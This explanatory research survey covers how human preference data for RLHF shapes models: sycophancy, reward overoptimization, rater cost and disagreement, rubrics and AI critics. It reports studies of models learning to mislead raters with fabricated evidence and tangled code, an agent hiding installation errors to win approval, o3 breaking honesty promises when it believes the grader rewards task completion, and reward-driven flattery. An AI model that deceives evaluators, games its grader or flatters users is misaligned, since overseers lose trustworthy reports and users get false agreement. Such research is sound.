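An answer should agree with the user when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that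 agreed less.

| The user's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding the many pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

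These results weaken the claim that raters simply like flattery. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user had a valid factual point than when the user made an invalid moral claim. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying because voters there favoured agreement most where it was least deserved. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' analysis, these figures don't control for the answers' other qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model which learns to reward agreement with valid claims could then reward agreement with invalid ones.

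Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had chosen each false answer as the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

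### Order of presentation and raters' stress

Lamparth and colleagues list answer position among the biases of reward models, but don't report how strongly it affects human raters. Showing the answers in random order keeps this bias from favouring either one, as it does with raters who always pick the first answer. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and whichever answer comes first gains ten percentage points. They choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, which averages to 70%.

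Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't remove biases about length or tone, because those are properties of the answer itself. It also doesn't remove what Lambert calls prefix bias in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, where the beginning of an answer disproportionately affects the rater's choice.

Raters' working conditions could also bias them in the same direction, but this is only a hypothesis so far. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress makes raters favour immediate, unconditional emotional support. The evidence on stress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show that stress changes how people compare answers.

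The proposal includes five predictions and a plan for testing them. The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional support grows as they see more distressing material, but testing it requires companies' private records. Outside researchers could test whether models have become more comforting on all prompts or, as the hypothesis predicts, mainly on prompts about distress.

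Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show how shared conditions can make a dataset seem more reliable than it is. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between judgements within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters.

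### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training makes a behaviour more common. Their theorem describes the ideal solution under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let s be the strength of optimisation, equal to 1/β for the β used earlier. (Shapira and colleagues use the symbol β for s, so in their paper a larger β means more pressure.)

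Training raises a behaviour exactly when the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average of exp(s × reward) than those that don't. Let p be the share of starting answers that show the behaviour. Let m₁ be the average of exp(s × reward) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the others. Then:

share after training − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

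The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(s × reward)/Z, so the share after training is p × m₁/Z. Subtracting p gives the formula. For a behaviour that comes in degrees, the average level changes by the covariance between the behaviour and exp(s × reward), divided by Z.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree with it. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. At a strength of 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to about 76%.

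The next table repeats the calculation for other preferences and strengths, again starting from 30%. A strength of 10 corresponds to a β of 0.1.

| Raters choose the agreeing answer | Share after training, s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% of the time | 32% | 41% | 54% |
| 56% of the time | 35% | 59% | 83% |
| 60% of the time | 39% | 76% | 96% |

The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the mistake. If it did so in only one answer in 1,000, a 60% preference and a strength of 5 would raise that share to less than 1%. A developer can therefore limit amplification by making the model reliable on a topic before this stage.

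The example assumes that all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers have another. If rewards vary, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and at a strength of 1 their share rises from 30% to about 49%. At a strength of 3, the rare high-reward corrections become most of the answers, and the share of agreeing answers falls to about 9%. The direction of change in a short training run may therefore not predict the direction in a longer one.

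### Measuring the raters' bias

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the raters with a measure they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. Take one agreeing and one correcting answer at random from the starting model, and let P be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing one. The bias is the average, over all such pairs, of

log(P / (1 − P))

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward exactly when this number is positive. When it is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement. If the fit is imperfect, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

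The measure can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where that answer is dangerously wrong. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because a 1% win rate is much further from even than a 60% win rate.

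Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models trained on human comparisons gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user or stood by the facts. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

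They then sampled N answers from a different model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-N). Increasing N made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. After reinforcement learning, the same model also agreed with users' mistakes more often than before.

The direction of these changes fits the theory, but the 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions, so the sets may also differ in length, warmth or assertiveness, and those differences may explain some of the reward gap.

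Sharma and colleagues' results also fit the idea that optimisation can either increase or reduce sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

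A reward model is an imperfect estimate of what raters want, and training eventually exploits its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models on its judgements. As training against a small reward model continued, that model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

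They measured how far the trained model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(probability now / probability at the start), the same quantity that the drift penalty multiplies by β. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning is approximately:

gain = d × (a − b × log d)

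The constants a and b depend partly on the size of the reward model and the amount of its training data. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Whatever the constants are, the formula implies that a model at twice that distance has 61% of the peak gain, and a model at 2.7 times that distance is no better than when it started.

In these experiments, a stronger drift penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Larger language models started out better and gained less from training, but they reached their best gold score at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones.

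The small reward models learned from the gold model's own judgements, so this decline can happen without any bias shared among raters. Shared bias could make the damage harder to see. If raters favour long answers, they may keep approving the model's answers even as these grow too long, and a developer who relies on their ratings would see no decline.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula above fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a developer should let the model drift given the number of comparisons available. Both the size of the gain and the point where it peaks must depend on the number of comparisons,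 so a drift limit that suits one dataset may be wrong for another.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do what it believes its grader rewards. A late version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

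### Changing who judges and what they are told

The most direct remedy is to collect less biased judgements. Lambert considers excess length and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce during training than sycophancy, which developers may not think to cover in raters' instructions. Instructions can also create a bias. For example, NVIDIA advises raters to lean towards the shorter answer in a tie, which gives them a shared reason to favour brevity.

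It may also help if the person who writes a prompt doesn't judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models, because they favour answers that share their misconceptions. The results for invalid moral claims fit this idea. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers in their own conversations, showed a much stronger preference for agreement than HH-RLHF's raters, who were told to choose as if they had written the request. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and raters, so a proper test would randomly assign people to judge answers to their own prompts or to someone else's. Lambert points out that separating the two roles is awkward in practice, because a live conversation can't continue until someone has chosen an answer.

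Developers can also rebalance data they already have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often raters reward agreement with valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the data so that training doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed. This requires reliable labels of which claims are valid, which are harder to get for moral disputes than for factual questions.

Replacing human raters with AI feedback doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values than with those that suppressed them. The researchers had chosen the values because they were likely to have this effect. When values were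 chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### Penalising agreement

If the raters' bias remains, the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/s) × log(m₁ / m₀)

In the earlier example, m₁/m₀ is 7.6 and s is 5, so the penalty is 0.41. This cancels the reward gap and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 30%. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. A developer who wants less than 30% agreement needs a larger penalty.

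Applying the penalty requires detecting both that the user's belief is false and that the answer agrees with it. An answer can endorse a belief by leaving out an objection, and training may produce phrasing that the detector misses. Penalising all agreement would avoid judging the user's claim, but it would also penalise agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

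Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. They added a user request for truthful responses to the conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored an answer. This made the reward model better at choosing truthful answers, but it still did much worse than an ideal judge.

### When a correction shifts the bias

Length is easy to measure, but removing all preference for it can also remove useful information. In work by Bu and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which raters preferred the longer answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

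Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can shift the pressure to another feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
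| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and the multiple-choice score showed no problem. But on open questions, the model trained with the largest penalty was wrong more often and expressed more confidence. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to the starting model's, so ordinary training on the reward did not cause these changes.

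Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer and which reward models already tend to score lower. That could explain the rise in confidence, but they didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence during training. A four-point rise in confidence also doesn't explain a 15-point fall in accuracy, so the penalty may have damaged the model's answers in some other way. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

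A penalty on length might also favour sycophantic answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment.

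A correction can also seem to work because the developer measures the bias in the wrong way. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method that estimates the typical reward for each length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to different prompts. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and among those answers, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

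Another method worked better. It finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to length and removes it. With four of the five reward models, answers chosen with this correction beat those chosen without it in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. With the fifth, they won only 46.2%.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful bias correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same correction can help one starting model and harm another, because optimisation favours different answers in each. None of the 30 published correction studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

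One recommended way to test a correction is to use it for best-of-N sampling or a short training run with at least two different starting models, then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new answers. These tests can still miss a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

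## What does expert judgement cost, and what goes wrong without it?

Training on human feedback relies on raters to tell good answers from bad ones. Raters without enough time or knowledge have to judge an answer by how it looks, and training may then improve only how answers look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge answers from before and after training.

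In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes at 240 words a minute. In the second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

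The models trained on substitutes for these raters' judgements. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each one.

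| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

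The models' true accuracy barely changed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that it went from about 52% to about 50% with the Chatbot Arena reward, which is no better than guessing. With the other reward for the reading task, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues checked whether raters had tried less hard with the trained models. On the reading task, raters used the full three minutes both times. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were more varied.

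The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. On the reading task, both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. On the programming task, the trained model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied on tests instead of reading it, and incorrect programs could pass every test a rater wrote. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's own. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its errors were easier to catch because the code was easier to read.

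### A failed replication

Chandna and colleagues found that the code for the reading task cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward models didn't receive the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward arguments for sounding correct.

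They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer Llama model and the full passages, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human ratings or retrain the models for the other two settings, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, the original researchers say that cutting text is common when computing power is limited. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

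The critique doesn't change the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after the models were trained. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary training has this effect. It is better evidence of what happens when a reward can't depend on the facts. In one of Wen and colleagues' own controls, models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less, which fits this reading.

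Two other papers offer some evidence of the same pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. The trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors.

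### Raters who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the effects of training when raters see only part of what a model did. For example, a rater may see an agent's final report but not the commands it ran. The rater forms a belief about the unseen part and bases their judgement on that belief as well as on what they saw.

Let J be the average true value of a model's work, and J_obs the average value that raters would give it based on what they see. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then:

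J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

With enough comparisons, ordinary training favours the behaviour with the highest J_obs. If that behaviour doesn't also have the highest J, it has a lower J than the best behaviour but a higher J_obs, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either raters overestimate it more than the best behaviour, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which they call overjustification when J is also lower, as it is here. The proof assumes that the same work always looks the same to the rater.

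The paper's main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
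|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training would teach this agent to hide errors. The rater would prefer a log that shows errors to an empty one only if they thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. If they assume that a silent log means the agent did nothing, training rewards long logs that prove the work was done, even if the raters would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

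A developer who knows what raters saw and believed can correct for some of their errors. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where ordinary training failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a developer can't infer from raters' choices how much they would mind the suppression, even with more judgements of the same log.

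*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the rater saw. If the reward model were trained on the full record, its data would pair hidden errors with high approval, and it could learn that raters like hidden errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead train a second model to look for deception in everything an agent did, and penalise the agent when a separate check supports the accusation.

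A rater can also read the whole document and miss something important because they lack expertise. For example, someone without legal training may not notice that a clause in a contract is unenforceable. Developers hire experts for such tasks.

### What experts charge

Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's reporting. Condensed matter physicists could get $170 and software engineers up to $120. Experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

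Most advertised rates are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects them from the job boards of companies that recruit raters and other AI trainers. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The table shows the highest and lowest median rates among the platforms the rate card compares.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
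| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Platforms hire in different countries, and a category such as law can include both paralegals and senior lawyers, so these gaps, the widest of which is tenfold, don't show that platforms pay such different rates for the same work. Location doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because the medians still ran from $24 to $300 among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined. Developers also pay more than the advertised rate, since the platform has to cover recruitment and quality checks and make a profit.

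The cost of each judgement depends on the rater's hourly rate and how long the judgement takes. Two of the times below come from studies not described earlier. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), lay raters checked individual sentences for factual accuracy, at a rate of about 25 sentences an hour. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers wrote reviews of short pieces of code, which took a median of about 50 minutes each.

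| Judgement | Time | At $12 an hour | At $150 an hour | At $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two short chatbot replies | 57 seconds | $0.19 | $2.38 | $4.75 |
| Check the facts in one sentence | 2.4 minutes | $0.48 | $6 | $12 |
| Compare two long answers with their source | 7 minutes | $1.40 | $17.50 | $35 |
| Judge an answer that needs careful checking | 10 minutes | $2 | $25 | $50 |
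| Review a program in writing | 50 minutes | – | $125 | $250 |
| Compare two pieces of professional work | over an hour | – | over $150 | over $300 |

At $25 each, 10,000 expert judgements cost $250,000 before the platform's charges. The same budget would buy more than a million quick comparisons at $0.19 each. The table shows that the type of task can affect cost more than the type of rater. A lawyer at $300 an hour who compares two short replies costs less than an expert at $150 an hour who spends ten minutes on one answer.

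Wen and colleagues paid raters for each judgement, and paid more for correct ones. A three-minute reading judgement earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. For programs, a correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. The raters therefore had a financial reason to be careful, but the trained models still misled them.

### What the extra money buys

Lay raters are often little help on specialist questions. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people online and gave them questions from existing tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, individuals were right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for GPT-5-mini, a small AI model. The raters usually didn't choose the correct option even though it was in front of them,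 whereas people can sometimes recognise a good answer to a question they couldn't answer themselves.

Hiring more lay raters only partly makes up for their lack of expertise. Taking the most common answer among the participants raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 38% to 44%. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the most common of about five or six verdicts per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many raters misjudged the same sentences.

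Practice helped more. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, individual accuracy had risen to 82.7%, higher than the accuracy of the earlier majority verdict. They averaged only 13 judgements an hour in the later round, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more time. A developer can sometimes get better judgements from lay raters by training them or slowing them down.

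Some tasks don't need experts. Xu and colleagues also asked people to detect deception in conversations from a social game called Hidden Agenda. The participants' majority verdict was right 83% of the time, about the same as the AI model's 82%.

General experience in a field may not be enough to judge a difficult item. The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code they reviewed. They still missed many bugs that other contractors had planted, and the researchers noted that the programmers sometimes didn't know the software library involved. A developer who pays for experts should therefore test them on items like the ones they will judge.

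### How much experts disagree

HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI answers to health questions, has one of the largest public collections of expert judgements. Physicians decided whether each answer met particular criteria, such as sending the user to emergency care when necessary. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

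The agreement rate of about 78% makes the task look easier than it was. Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

Strict or lenient physicians account for very little of this disagreement. Differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and how a particular physician saw it. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so screening out raters, which can work well when some are careless, would have achieved almost nothing here.

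Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguously worded, with odds more than twice as high as for clear cases. They disagreed no more than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling gaps in the conversation before asking physicians for a verdict. This might help a little, but missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

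Agreement was higher when physicians had an answer key. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark short answers as correct or incorrect while looking at a reference answer. The physicians' average kappa was 0.61, but they agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. The two studies differ in many other ways, but it makes sense that physicians would agree more on "Is this the right diagnosis?" than on "Does this answer explain the risk well enough?"

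*ClinConsensus* (2026) offers a limited check on whether seniority matters. It compared 90 physicians, mostly residents still in specialist training, with 45 others, mostly fully qualified attending physicians. Across 82,500 matched decisions on whether answers met set criteria, the two groups agreed substantially but unevenly. Cheaper residents may therefore do nearly as well on some criteria, though agreement rates can't show which group was right when they differed.

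An expert's verdict is expensive, and a single one is worth less to a developer when experts disagree. Two physicians may judge the same borderline answer differently. Paying for a second opinion on every answer doubles the cost, and most of the extra money goes on answers where the two agree.

### Writing the criteria once

Rubrics spread the cost of an expert over many answers. The expert writes the criteria for a prompt once and gives each one a number of points, and a model then applies them to every answer. A common way to calculate the score is:

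score = points earned / highest possible total

Suppose a physician writes three criteria for grading answers to a question about chest pain. An answer gets 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, gets 3 for listing warning signs, and loses 4 for recommending a drug without asking about other medicines. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but also recommends a drug without asking gets 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8, a score of about 0.13.

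If the physician charges $150 an hour and takes 40 minutes to write the rubric, it costs $100. If a model then uses the rubric to grade 64 answers, the expert's cost is $1.56 per answer, compared with $25 if the physician spends ten minutes judging each one. The expert's cost is the same either way at four answers, and the rubric saves money beyond that. The saving is greatest in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained writes many answers to the same prompt.

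Models can often apply criteria about as consistently as people do. In HealthBench, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and so did agreement between physicians and the AI grader. Philipp and colleagues found that their best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians averaged 0.71 with the consensus of the others.

Published rates of agreement between AI judges and human raters vary widely. An AI judge and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 criteria in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026). In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), an AI judge matched three experts on an average of 80.1% of ratings. Neither rate is corrected for chance agreement, and the first study used answers from only one model.

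High agreement on existing answers doesn't guarantee that a rubric is a good training target. Under Lang and colleagues' theory, the judge can't see a fault that no criterion covers. The model can earn a full score while that fault gets worse, just as the software agent gains by hiding its errors. An expert writing a rubric has to foresee these faults instead of just noticing them in an answer.

Rubrics can improve training, as they did for the critics described earlier that learned from lists of points drawn from human comments. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues' supportive rubrics increased inappropriate agreement because of the criteria they contained, and a more accurate judge would not have solved that problem.

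An AI judge can also introduce its own errors. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. A developer who uses one model as both student and judge could therefore reward whatever that model already tends to write. Physicians could decline to judge questions outside their expertise, and did so more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine AI judges almost never declined. If a judge always gives a verdict, the developer can't tell from its verdicts which answers to send to an expert.

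### AI critics

A model can also help the rater find mistakes. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on code. Such comments are hard to judge, because a rater who can't find the bug doesn't know whether the critic has missed it. The researchers therefore asked contractors to plant a bug in a working answer, describe it, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. This way, the contractors knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

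CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing code on their own. For code with natural errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Natural errors were easier for people, partly because the researchers had chosen errors that a rater had already noticed.

The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. This is partly a matter of how many comments it makes. The researchers generated 28 possible critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest value of:

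reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus increased both the number of real bugs caught and the number of false ones reported. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer made-up ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they were likely to miss any bug that CriticGPT had missed.

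In another test, CriticGPT checked ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person who saw its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques, the rate was 6%. The difference suggests that a critic can direct expensive reviewers to answers worth checking, although about three in four flagged answers had no fault that the reviewer considered serious. The difference doesn't measure how much a critique helps a rater, because the first group contained only answers that the critic had flagged.

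McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better-checked feedback trains a better model. They say critics could remove some human biases but add new ones. If every rater uses the same critic, its mistakes become a bias they all share.

### Helping raters without steering them

Jain and colleagues tested how much of an AI model's work to show a rater. Their model checked the facts in 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7% of them, well above the lay raters' accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while the lay raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict for those 280 sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

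The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing raters the model's reasoning and verdict helped when the model was right, but made them significantly less accurate when the model was wrong. Showing only the model's search results and selected quotations worked better. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, and didn't fall where the model was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

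Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer significantly improved their accuracy, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Xu and colleagues had less success on a wider range of tasks. Dividing questions between people and GPT-5-mini according to the model's confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of questions, and its confidence didn't predict which ones. Jain and colleagues' method had worked because their model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

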